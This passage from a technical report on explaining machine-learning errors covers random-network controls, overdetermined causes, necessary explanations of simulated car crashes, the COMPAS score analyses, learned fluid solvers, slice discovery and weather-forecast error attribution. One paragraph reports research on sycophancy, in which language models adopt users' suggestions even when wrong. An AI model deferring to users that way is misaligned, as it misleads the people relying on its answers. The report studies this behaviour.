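| Misspecification | No surrogate of the permitted type answers the questions well | A straight line fitted to a symmetric curve |
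| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible surrogates answer the questions equally well | Two rules about different inputs give the same forecast for every applicant on record |
| Mismatch | The quantity measured is not what the claim is about | High average fidelity offered as evidence about errors |

An explanation is *identifiable* if the answers to the chosen questions rule out every rival explanation. More answers to the same questions reduce estimation error but can't distinguish surrogates whose answers would always match.

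### Trying the method on a random network

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the people's emotions. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

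A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon. It has not learned anything, so if a method finds a convincing mechanism in it, the same finding in a trained network is weak evidence. To carry out this control, researchers analyse the trained network and B randomised copies of it in the same way, and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

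If none of 20 copies scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small p means a random network would rarely do as well.

The paper applies this to *probes*, simple classifiers or formulas used to read a property from a network's internal activity. Using any layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But at every layer, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Probes can work on random copies because much of the information is already in the words and remains after passing through random layers.

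A probe for errors needs a different control. Researchers could use another of the paper's suggested comparisons, shuffling the labels that mark which answers were wrong and repeating the analysis. This would show whether the probe's signal accompanies errors, but not whether it causes them. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing a strong signal of failure didn't improve accuracy, as an earlier section described.

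### Two routes to the same mistake

Explanations can be non-identifiable for two different reasons. One is *underspecification*, where the evidence fits several explanations. Suppose the bank's network refuses creditworthy applicants from one district, and everyone from that district in the records applied on paper while everyone else applied online. The records can't show whether the network is reacting to the district or to the paper form. The paper's main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the types of surrogate allowed. In this case, one could also test the network with an online application from the district.

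*Overdetermination* means that the network has several routes to the same answer, each sufficient on its own. The paper's minimal example also works for an error. Suppose two internal parts, A and B, both switch on for applicants from the district, and the network refuses anyone for whom either part is on. Removing just one part changes nothing, because the other still causes the refusal. A researcher who ablates one part at a time would conclude that neither matters.

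Looking for a circuit doesn't solve the problem. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both refuse the same applicants as the network, so both have perfect fidelity and reproduce every error. Telling them apart requires interventions. The table shows the network's decisions for an otherwise sound applicant and the decisions each circuit predicts.

| Applicant and change | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
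|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the district, no change | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| From elsewhere, no change | Lend | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| From the district, A off | Refuse | Lend | Refuse | Refuse |
| From the district, B off | Refuse | Refuse | Lend | Refuse |
| From the district, both off | Lend | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| From elsewhere, A on | Refuse | Refuse | Lend | Refuse |
| From elsewhere, B on | Refuse | Lend | Refuse | Refuse |

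Only the circuit with both A and B matches every row. A preference for small circuits would have ruled it out, and couldn't have chosen between the other two because A and B play identical roles. Reproducing errors is therefore not enough to establish a cause, although earlier sections used it to expose poor surrogates. A developer who trusted the first circuit and deleted A would find that the network still refused the same people.

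This example is easy because we know where the two routes are. In a large network, a backup route may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers may not know which interventions would reveal it. High interchange-intervention accuracy for one simple model also doesn't rule out high accuracy for an incompatible one. If researchers can map a model's variables to internal values in very flexible ways, even a random network can appear to implement that model.

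### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Philosophers have a version of the same puzzle, in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest and either match alone would have burned it down. Neither arsonist made a difference, since the other's match would have burned the forest anyway, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused the fire. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use a theory that counts both arsonists as causes, and apply it to crashes of a simulated car driven by a neural network.

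The car drives along a track with obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash on an otherwise empty track. Elimelech and colleagues found such sets for 32 crashes by removing obstacles and rerunning the simulation. On tracks with 15 obstacles, a typical explanation contained three.

A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash, because they can keep the obstacles it identifies, vary the rest and collect more examples, but it doesn't necessarily help them prevent the crash. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues describe a crash for which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does. The paper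 calls this pair a *necessary explanation*, a minimal set whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. Obstacles 1 and 3 can't produce the crash on their own, so neither kind of explanation can replace the other.

In the bank's network, A and B are each a sufficient explanation of the wrong refusals, but the necessary explanation is both together. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which shows whether the circuit is sufficient. Repairing the error requires a necessary explanation.

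Finding the smallest necessary explanation can require an enormous number of simulations, so Yaacov and colleagues use a shortcut. They first try removing 50 random sets of obstacles, one set at a time, and note which removals prevent the crash. Each obstacle gets a score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest crash-preventing set that contains it. If obstacles 1 and 3 form the smallest such set, each scores ½. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of score until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any it didn't need to remove.

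They tested this on 15 track designs in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes for each design and 15 to 19 obstacles per track. The shortcut needed 5 to 78 percent fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in every combination of design and number of obstacles. The smallest reductions were in MetaDrive, the more challenging of the two simulators.

Necessary explanations also helped to find similar scenes in which the car didn't crash. A rival method, DeCaF, guides its search with a surrogate for the car, a decision tree fitted to earlier simulations. With 400 simulations per crash, the new method succeeded at least as often as DeCaF and random search, and in almost every setting it changed the scene less. On the straight MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.21, compared with 0.39 for DeCaF and 0.42 for random search. For this purpose,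 intervening on the system to find out what mattered worked better than fitting a surrogate to its past behaviour.

Both studies count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. Without this rule, an explanation might be about some other crash. But under this rule, removing a "necessary" set might only make the car hit something else. An intervention on a language model can likewise replace one wrong answer with another, so researchers should check that the new answer is correct. These explanations can also show which obstacles to move, but not why the network steered badly around them.

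### One mechanism or any useful surrogate?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to describe what is really inside the network. Realists think that a network implements a particular mechanism and that an explanation should describe it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities in the model, trace a continuous causal chain from them to the behaviour, and make predictions that could turn out false. They discuss two teams that studied the same model on the same task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms, both apparently valid. They recommend choosing between such explanations by looking for qualities that tend to accompany truth, such as simplicity and success on new data.

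Pragmatists accept any surrogate that answers the question at hand. *Dead Salmons* takes this view and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted surrogates and the measure of discrepancy, how well each surrogate does is objective. The paper also points out that realists need identifiability as much as anyone, because evidence that fits several mechanisms can't show which one is real.

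For explaining errors, the pragmatic standard seems good enough, provided the questions include the change someone intends to make. The circuit containing only A is a good surrogate for predicting whom the bank will refuse, but a bad one for deciding what to delete. Realists are still right to insist on real parts, because those are the only parts anyone can change. If a surrogate contains a variable that corresponds to nothing in the network or its input, nobody can test whether changing it would correct the error.

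### Testing a proposed cause

Anyone who can intervene on the target model can test a proposed cause of its errors.

1. Name a cause that someone could change, and write down what should happen when they do.
2. Collect cases in which the cause is present and the model is wrong, along with similar cases in which it is right.
3. Change the cause in the target model or its input, not just in the surrogate. Count how many wrong answers become right.
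4. Make a change of similar size somewhere else, such as ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads, to see whether any disturbance would have done the same.
5. Count what else changes, especially right answers that become wrong.

If changing the proposed cause doesn't remove the error, that cause may be irrelevant, or another cause may be enough to produce the same answer. Changing several suspected causes together can help distinguish these possibilities. Introducing the proposed cause into cases the model gets right can also show whether the same error appears.

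If a change removes the error, its side effects also matter. On a yes-or-no task, reversing every answer corrects all the errors without explaining any of them. The test proposed earlier for Haiku's "known answer" features therefore counts right answers as well as wrong ones. Even a correction without side effects doesn't show where the fault lies, since changing either the input or the model can remove the same error.

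A remedy's side effects can also be evidence about the cause of an error. If models gave in to users because they sought approval, an instruction not to defer to users should not change how they respond to a textbook. When Shapira and colleagues tried such instructions and other remedies, the models became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources as well as from users. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for two smaller ones. Deleting a small set of weights that supported sycophancy had a similar effect, though the models' other abilities remained largely intact.

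This also makes a low sycophancy score hard to interpret. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. In half of these questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so rejecting it left the error in place. Researchers should run the same check on the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found. They could ablate the heads and test whether the model still accepts a correction from a textbook.

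## Comparing the system with recorded outcomes

The tests at the end of the previous section start from a list of wrong answers and a suspected cause. Recorded outcomes provide the list and can also suggest a cause. If an analyst fits one simple model to the target model's outputs and a similar one to the outcomes, the difference between the two simple models describes the target model's errors.

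### Subtracting one simple model from another

Suppose the bank's analyst has old applications with both the network's forecasts and the actual repayments. The analyst picks a few features, such as income and years in the job, and uses least squares to fit a linear formula to the forecasts. Then they fit a formula with the same features to the same applicants' repayments. If P stands for the fitting step, P(f) is the list of fitted values for the forecasts and P(y) is the list for the repayments. The two lists satisfy

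P(y) − P(f) = P(y − f)

This works because each fitted value in least squares is a weighted sum of the numbers being fitted, and the weights depend only on the features. The weights are therefore the same whether the simple model is fitted to the outputs f or the outcomes y, so subtracting one fit from the other gives the same result as fitting the errors directly. The difference between the two models is the part of the error that a simple model of that type can describe.

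Here is an example with three cases and a straight line as the simple model.

| x | f | y | Error, y − f | P(f) | P(y) | P(y) − P(f) | Error left undescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At x = 1, the weights are −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. The weighted sum of the outcomes is 0 + 1/3 + 25/6 = 4.5, and the weighted sum of the outputs is 0 + 1/3 + 10/6 = 2.

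The surrogate P(f) has perfect fidelity because the outputs already lie on a straight line, but it doesn't reveal the system's errors. The difference between the two lines shows that the outputs are too low on average and that the shortfall grows with x. This difference also implies small errors at −1 and 0, where there are none, and the last column corrects for this. A decision tree with one split, fitted directly to the errors, would fit all three exactly. So how much of an error counts as simple depends on which simple models the analyst allows.

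The identity requires both models to be fitted by ordinary least squares to the same records, using the same features. It can fail for decision trees, because a tree fitted to the outputs may split in different places from one fitted to the outcomes. It can also fail for any method that chooses its own features, as LIME does. In those cases it makes more sense to fit the surrogate to y − f directly. Where the identity holds, it can be applied to pairs of models like Eshbaugh's two linear formulas for insurance costs, one fitted to the network's outputs and one to the costs. If both came from the same records, subtracting one from the other would give the linear part of the network's error.

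When y is a real outcome, some of y − f comes from chance events, such as an employer closing. The analyst therefore needs many records and a way to judge which differences are larger than chance would produce.

### Two additive models of a risk score

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a comparison of this kind for risk scores that outsiders can't query. It needs only a set of records containing the score, the outcome and at least some of the features. They fitted a *mimic model* to the scores and an *outcome model* to the outcomes, both of the form

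h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is a curve that gives one feature's contribution to the prediction, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The models add these contributions together, so an analyst can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic model's. Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk to people of that age than the outcomes warrant.

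The identity holds only approximately for these models, which build their curves from small decision trees and predict yes-or-no outcomes on a different scale from the scores. To make the curves comparable, Tan and colleagues first checked how each score related to the actual frequency of the outcome. For one Chicago police score, risk hardly changed with the score below 350 and then rose sharply. They stretched such scores to remove the distortion, because a difference between two curves might otherwise reflect only their units.

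The method was tested on two scores whose workings were partly known. One was a published formula for estimating whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Using data from 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded features, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave the other features zero.

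The Chicago score estimates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight. The mimic model gave importance only to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. A surrogate for the score alone could not show whether the unused features contained information about risk. The outcome model gave importance to them, so they did contain information that the score left out.

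Rudin would replace COMPAS, a proprietary score, with three rules. Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS knows the correct explanation of its scores. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the records from Broward County, Florida. The recorded outcome was whether a person was arrested again within two years.

| Feature | How the score compares with the outcomes |
|---|---|
| Prior offences | Close agreement |
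| Age | Close agreement from 20 to 70, too low at 18 and 19, some disagreement above 70 |
| Race | Too high for African Americans, too low for white defendants |
| Gender | Too high for women, too low for men |

Tan and colleagues give several possible explanations for each of these differences. Some groups might be too rare for either model to learn well. Only 3 percent of the defendants were between 18 and 20, 0.5 percent were over 70 and 19 percent were women. COMPAS might be too simple to represent combinations of features. In the outcome data, the effect of being very young depended strongly on gender, the type of charge and the length of stay in jail, and a formula that can't express this might compensate by giving all teenagers a low score. COMPAS's designers might have kept it simple on purpose at extreme ages. The system might also use information missing from the records. Further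 tests would be needed to determine which explanation is right.

The same caution applies to the analysis of Lending Club, a company that rates personal loans. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model showed a much weaker effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings slowly, but the curves alone don't show this.

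### Testing for missing information

Missing information is the only explanation that could be partly checked. Suppose a bank's score uses the financial health of each applicant's employer, but the analyst's records leave this out. The mimic model will then predict scores poorly for people who work for failing firms, because it lacks the information that lowered their scores. The outcome model will predict defaults poorly for the same people, because the employer's health also affects whether they default. So if the score uses information that is missing from the records and helps predict the outcome, the two models should tend to make errors on the same cases.

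For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13. For the other three scores, it was zero or very close to it. The COMPAS correlation is weak but consistent with the finding that no mimic model came closer to the scores than about 2 points on a ten-point scale. Even a random forest, which can represent complicated rules, did no better. The shortage of records was not the cause, since adding 3,000 defendants reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

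COMPAS counts scores up to 4 as low risk and scores from 5 to 7 as medium, so a miss of 2 points can easily change someone's category. The test also would not detect errors caused by COMPAS relying on an answer that had no bearing on future arrests. Leaving out that answer would not make the outcome model less accurate, so the two sets of misses would not be correlated.

### What the COMPAS dispute was about

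ProPublica collected the Broward County records for its own investigation. Its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* begins by comparing the scores with the outcomes, without a surrogate. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

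ProPublica then built a simple model of the score, a logistic regression that predicted which of 6,172 defendants had received a medium or high rating. Its inputs were race, gender, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether a new arrest followed. According to ProPublica, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher rating, controlling for the other factors.

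The published coefficients show that this figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and is not arrested again. The formula gives him an 18 percent chance of a higher rating if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. If he had ten prior offences, the chances would be 76 and 84 percent, so he would be only 10 percent more likely to get a higher rating if he were Black.

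A surrogate for COMPAS wouldn't normally include new arrests, because they happen after COMPAS assigns its scores. But including them makes the surrogate more informative about errors, because if two people have the same outcome, any difference between their scores is also a difference between their errors.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, also found that a formula including race predicts the score well, but they argue that this does not show that COMPAS depends on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these records, so if a formula represents age badly, the race term can compensate. Rudin also argues that ProPublica's formula did not explain COMPAS.

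Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. Its documentation describes a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight. They looked at the lowest raw scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, the scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

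Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from every score and used four methods to predict the remainder. Adding race as an input barely improved the predictions. With boosted decision trees, for example, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. The researchers hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

ProPublica's published formula puts age into three bands, so Rudin and colleagues are wrong to say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. But the bands are crude enough to treat an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike, so race could still be partly standing in for age.

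The small improvement from adding race is also less reassuring than it looks. If two groups of equal size differ by d points on average, and the model's other inputs carry no information about group membership, leaving the group out adds d²/4 to the mean squared error. By this formula, the figures for all four methods imply a difference of about 0.2 points, which for a defendant under 33 is equivalent to being three or four years younger.

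That difference may not come from race, however. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, and the records lack all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. If the answers to these items differ between racial groups, race will act as a proxy for them in any simple model of the score. Rudin and colleagues point out that this affects additive models too, and Tan and colleagues' test had already suggested that information was missing. The records alone can't show whether the difference comes from race. Someone who could run COMPAS could investigate by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed.

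Missing information is a much smaller problem for claims about where the errors are. Suppose that, among people who are alike in every recorded respect, COMPAS scores Black defendants higher than their later arrests warrant. This is a fact about its errors, whether the cause is race, the missing answers or something else. So if new arrests are a fair measure of reoffending, which the next section discusses, the racial difference that Tan and colleagues found describes the score's errors, but the claim that COMPAS penalises people for their race needs more evidence.

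We can't infer the cause of the gap in wrong ratings from the gap itself either. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

Critics and defenders of COMPAS have continued to reanalyse the data. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a US courts journal, concluded that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three causal inference methods and estimated that Black defendants receive scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people. It also estimated that Hispanic defendants receive scores 5 to 9 percent higher, whereas ProPublica's formula gave them a lower chance of a high rating than comparable white defendants. The two analyses used different comparison groups and controls, which may explain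 the discrepancy. But the three methods can adjust only for characteristics in the data, so they still cannot account for the missing questionnaire answers.

### Errors with a physical meaning

It is easier to study errors when an analyst can compute the right answer for any input. Oubari (2026), in *Structured Extrema Errors in Classical Surrogates for Viscous Burgers*, did this for four learned solvers of the Burgers equation, a simplified description of how a fluid's speed u changes along a line:

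∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x²

The first term on the right is *advection*, in which the fluid's motion carries the pattern of speeds along. The second is *diffusion*, which smooths out peaks and troughs faster when the viscosity ν is higher. Oubari calls the solvers surrogates because they stand in for a slower simulation. In this report, the solvers are the target models, and the simulation supplies the outcomes.

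Each of the four solvers receives the viscosity and the speeds at 128 points, and predicts the speeds a moment later. Kernel ridge and linear ridge are forms of regression, while ExtraTrees and random forest average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

The kernel solver's largest errors were disproportionately close to predicted peaks and troughs. Points within three steps of one made up 23.9 percent of the grid but had 39.6 percent of the largest 5 percent of errors, so most of the large errors were still elsewhere.

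To describe the errors compactly, Oubari supposed that the true state is the predicted state with a slight change in amplitude, a slight sideways shift and a little extra smoothing. If these changes are small,

y − f ≈ αf + δ ∂f/∂x + β ∂²f/∂x²

where α, δ and β are the amounts of amplitude change, shift and smoothing. At the top of a peak the slope ∂f/∂x is zero, so a small shift has almost no effect there, whereas the curvature ∂²f/∂x² usually isn't zero. In a separate test with many more predictions, curvature alone accounted for 24 percent of the variation in error at predicted peaks and slope for 0.3 percent. Across all points, curvature accounted for only 9 percent, so this is mainly an account of errors at the extremes.

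Curvature also drives diffusion in the Burgers equation, so the solver might be smoothing too little. To test this, Oubari calculated the equation's advection and diffusion terms from each prediction and measured how well they accounted for errors near peaks and troughs. Oubari scored both the solvers and the fitted formulas on simulation runs not used to train or fit them. As a control, Oubari shifted the diffusion values sideways so that they no longer lined up with the points they came from.

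| Solver | R² with all terms | Loss without advection | Loss without diffusion | Loss with diffusion misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.420 | 0.032 | 0.386 | 0.392 |
| Linear ridge | 0.534 | 0.051 | 0.407 | 0.438 |
| ExtraTrees | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | below 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

(The two diffusion losses for the random forest exceed its R² because R² can fall below zero on new data.)

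The idea that the two ridge solvers smooth too little fits their errors well. At moderate and high viscosity, they behaved as if the fluid had only 68 to 75 percent of its real viscosity. A measure of fine detail that didn't use the errors was 2.4 to 4.8 times as high in their predictions as in the true states. At low viscosity the results were less consistent, and at the lowest setting the kernel solver seemed to smooth too much.

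The errors of all four solvers form curved branches near the peaks and troughs when plotted against predicted speed, but diffusion accounts for almost none of the tree-based solvers' errors. Oubari attributes the shared pattern to geometry, because speed and curvature vary together in a characteristic way around any smooth peak. Someone who inferred a lack of smoothing from the plots would have had good evidence for the other two solvers but almost none for the tree-based ones.

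Oubari also used the pattern to correct the kernel solver. The correction relied only on the prediction and the viscosity, and it reduced the mean squared error on new runs by 31 percent. When the solver used its own predictions as inputs for 20 steps, the correction reduced the final relative error from 0.935 to 0.616. The largest errors near peaks were the hardest to remove.

The errors are therefore partly predictable from the shape of the prediction. This doesn't confirm the smoothing explanation, because the correction model could use the speed, slope and curvature in any combination. A more direct test would smooth each prediction by the missing amount and change nothing else. Even if that reduced the errors, it would identify the kind of mistake the solver makes without explaining why training led to it.

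### Searching for groups with high error

Oubari knew enough physics to guess which terms might matter. Without such knowledge, an analyst can use a *slice discovery* tool, which searches for groups of inputs where a model often goes wrong. Some tools try combinations of recorded features, and the bank might use one to find that its network does worst on self-employed applicants under 30. Others cluster images or texts that the model represents in similar ways.

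A search through enough groups of inputs will usually find one with a high error rate by chance. To check for this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose that the analyst list some yes-or-no properties of the inputs before looking at the errors, then compare the error rates of inputs with and without each property. The analyst also shuffles each property's labels among the inputs to see how large a difference can arise by chance. Properties with clearly larger differences than the shuffled labels produce are tested on a second set of inputs, where the difference must have the same sign and be at least 10 percentage points.

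The researchers tested their method on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, using a task they designed in which the model had to find a code by following links between tables. The model was wrong on 65 percent of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5 percent of the others, and the researchers confirmed the difference with their method. The long-chain questions come closer than most groups to identifying a cause of error, because the researchers set the length of the chain themselves. In several cases the model answered with a code from partway along the chain, as if it had stopped early.

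The method confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, although a search tool called SliceLine had found groups with error rates of up to 57 percent on one and 93 percent on the other, compared with overall rates of 44 and 51 percent. One of the properties examined had a difference of 36 points on the inputs used to select it, but only 5 points on new inputs.

These results don't show that the model's errors on the benchmarks are random. With so few examples, the method would confirm a real 15-point difference less than 10 percent of the time. The difference would have to be 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it about 80 percent of the time. Repantis and colleagues also found that a standard statistical correction did as well as the method on the real data and gave fewer false alarms in simulations, so checking on new inputs matters more than the choice of method.

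People can also misread a group that a tool has found. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, and the researchers checked the descriptions on new photographs. The share of correct descriptions was 35 percent for random samples of the model's failures, 49 percent for sets found by the search tool PlaneSpot, and 73 percent for sets found by another, Domino. Only Domino's improvement over the random samples was statistically significant.

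A description that fitted most of the photographs in a set was no more likely to be right than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools pick out failures. Someone who sees ten photographs of snowy stations where the model missed the train may blame the snow, even though the model could have found the train at a hundred other snowy stations. For three-quarters of the sets from the tools, the three students who saw the set did not all give the same description.

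### Why a group is not yet a cause

Even a correctly described group shows only where the errors are, not why they occur. For example, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used a benchmark of 886 test settings with known problem groups of three types. In some settings a misleading correlation in the data causes the errors, while in others the group is rare or its labels are unreliable. All three types have high error rates, but they call for different remedies. Collecting more examples could help with a rare group but would do little good if the new labels were as unreliable as the old.

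A well-known group of errors may also have a more specific cause than its name suggests. In the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds are shown on land and most water birds on water, so classifiers tend to do worse on land birds shown on water. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) examined a classifier that first judges features such as the bird's size and the background, then predicts the type of bird from those judgements alone. It correctly classified about 80 percent of the land birds on water, so the background alone didn't determine whether it failed.

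In one group of failures, the classifier had wrongly identified land birds as medium-sized. About 94 percent of medium-sized birds in this dataset are water birds, and the share is close to 100 percent when there is a lake in the background. The error therefore seems to require both a lake in the background and a mistake about size.

Konforti and colleagues find groups like this by changing the classifier's judgements one at a time and measuring how much its final answer changes. They then look for the judgements that matter most in determining which group a failure belongs to. Neither measure shows whether correcting a judgement would correct the answer. That would be easy to check with this type of classifier by setting the size to its true value and seeing whether the answer becomes "land bird".

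In some groups, all the important judgements were right but the final answer was still wrong, usually because the combination of features was rare in training. Better recognition of individual features would not fix those errors. The high error rate alone would not have distinguished them from errors caused by misjudging a feature.

Different groups of errors can also share a cause. *HiBug2* (2025) reports an attempt to fix a classifier's errors on sitting white teddy bears using 20 more images of them. The paper suggests that fixing one such group can also improve results on overlapping groups, such as other white objects. Counting each group as a separate fault would then overestimate the number of faults.

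In *Why is the prediction wrong?*, Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues (2023) try to infer the type of cause directly from a wrong answer. For classifiers that do poorly even on their training data, they distinguish two possibilities. The model may be too simple to separate the classes, in which case a more powerful one would help. Or the classes may overlap, so that similar inputs have different outcomes and no model could separate them with the information available.

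Zhou and colleagues examine the training examples most similar to the misclassified input. They record, among other things, how often the model is right about those examples and how far away the examples of each class are. A small decision tree then chooses the diagnosis, which it did with more than 80 percent accuracy. To know the right diagnoses, however, they had to create the faults themselves, by weakening a good model or removing information from the data, and real errors may not fit these categories as clearly.

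The distinction still helps the bank decide what to do next. If its forecasts are wrong because the network is too simple, its engineers should improve the network. If they are wrong because applicants who gave identical answers repaid different amounts, the bank needs to add another question to the form.

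## Checking the measurements behind an error

Before the bank improves its network or adds a question to its form, it should check that the forecast was wrong. The comparisons in the previous section mostly assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct and that the model had received accurate inputs. If either assumption is false, an error in the data can look like a fault in the model.

### One gap, four sources

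For the borrower in the first section, the network forecast 90 and the ledger shows 40. At least four stories fit these numbers.

- The application was inaccurate. It gave the borrower 20 years in the job instead of 2. With the right entry, the network would have forecast 40.
- The network was at fault. Every entry was accurate, but the network gave too much weight to long employment.
- The ledger measured the wrong thing. It counts payments up to the end of the agreed term, but the bank wanted to know how much it would eventually get back. The borrower had paid 40 percent by the end of the term and reached 90 percent a year later.
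- The ledger was inaccurate. The borrower paid 90 percent on time, but a clerk credited more than half of it to someone else's account.

Let x be the application as written and x* the application with accurate entries. Let t be what the bank wanted to know, y the ledger's figure, and y* what the ledger would show if nobody had made a mistake in it. Then

y − f(x) = [f(x*) − f(x)] + [t − f(x*)] + [y* − t] + [y − y*]

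The brackets are the contributions of the inputs, the model, the choice of target and the record, in that order.

| Source of the gap | f(x) | f(x*) | t | y* | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Choice of target | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Record | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |

The bank sees only the first and last numbers in each row, which are always 90 and 40. A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs would therefore give the same explanation in all four cases, and comparing the network with the ledger would give the same error of −50.

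Real cases can combine several sources of error, and their contributions can cancel, so something can be wrong even when the gap is zero. The model's contribution also includes chance and anything the form doesn't cover.

### Tracing a forecast error back to its start

Weather forecasting is useful for studying this problem because every forecast can be compared with an outcome within days, and researchers can easily rerun a forecast from a different starting point. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. Feeding its predictions back into the network extends the forecast to ten days or more.

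The starting state consists of millions of numbers, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at many heights above each point on a grid. Because nobody measures them all, they come from a *reanalysis*, an estimate that combines past observations with a physics-based forecasting model. The studies below mainly use a reanalysis called ERA5 for both the starting states and the outcomes.

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, so software can work backwards from a forecast error and compute its gradient, which shows how sensitive the error is to each number in the starting state. If L is the average squared forecast error and η is a small step size, the update

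x_new = x − η ∂L/∂x

moves every number in the direction that reduces the error.

Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, used such gradients to map where changes to the starting state would most affect a forecast's error. One forecast began on 23 September 2022, as Hurricane Ian was forming in the Caribbean. For the first eight days, the error depended mostly on winds over the Caribbean. By days 10 and 12, it also depended on conditions upstream, over the Pacific, Asia and Europe. The map implied that moving the jet stream slightly south in the starting state would have improved the forecast.

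Perkan and colleagues measured error as an absolute difference. For a single forecast value, the gradient of that difference is the gradient of the forecast, with the sign reversed if the forecast was too low. A strong sensitivity therefore means that changing the measurement would change the forecast, whether or not the original measurement was accurate. It doesn't show that the jet stream was in the wrong place.

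Perkan and colleagues' second method replaces the model's predictions in one region with ERA5 values throughout the forecast, then measures whether forecasts elsewhere improve. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere significantly improved forecasts for the middle latitudes. Correcting the tropics made no significant difference there, even though the gradients showed that errors in part of the middle latitudes were sensitive to humidity near the equator. They suggest that this influence may be negligible compared with that of nearer regions.

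Correcting the lowest layer also made some forecasts of pressure patterns worse, particularly high above the tropics. Two faults may have been partly cancelling each other, so that repairing only one increased the error. A repair can therefore be correct even if the forecasts don't improve.

### Adjusting the starting state

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used gradients to search for a starting state from which GraphCast would forecast accurately.

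1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 starting state, and compare the forecast with ERA5 every six hours.
2. Compute the gradient and adjust the starting state slightly to reduce the average error.
3. Repeat this up to 100 times.
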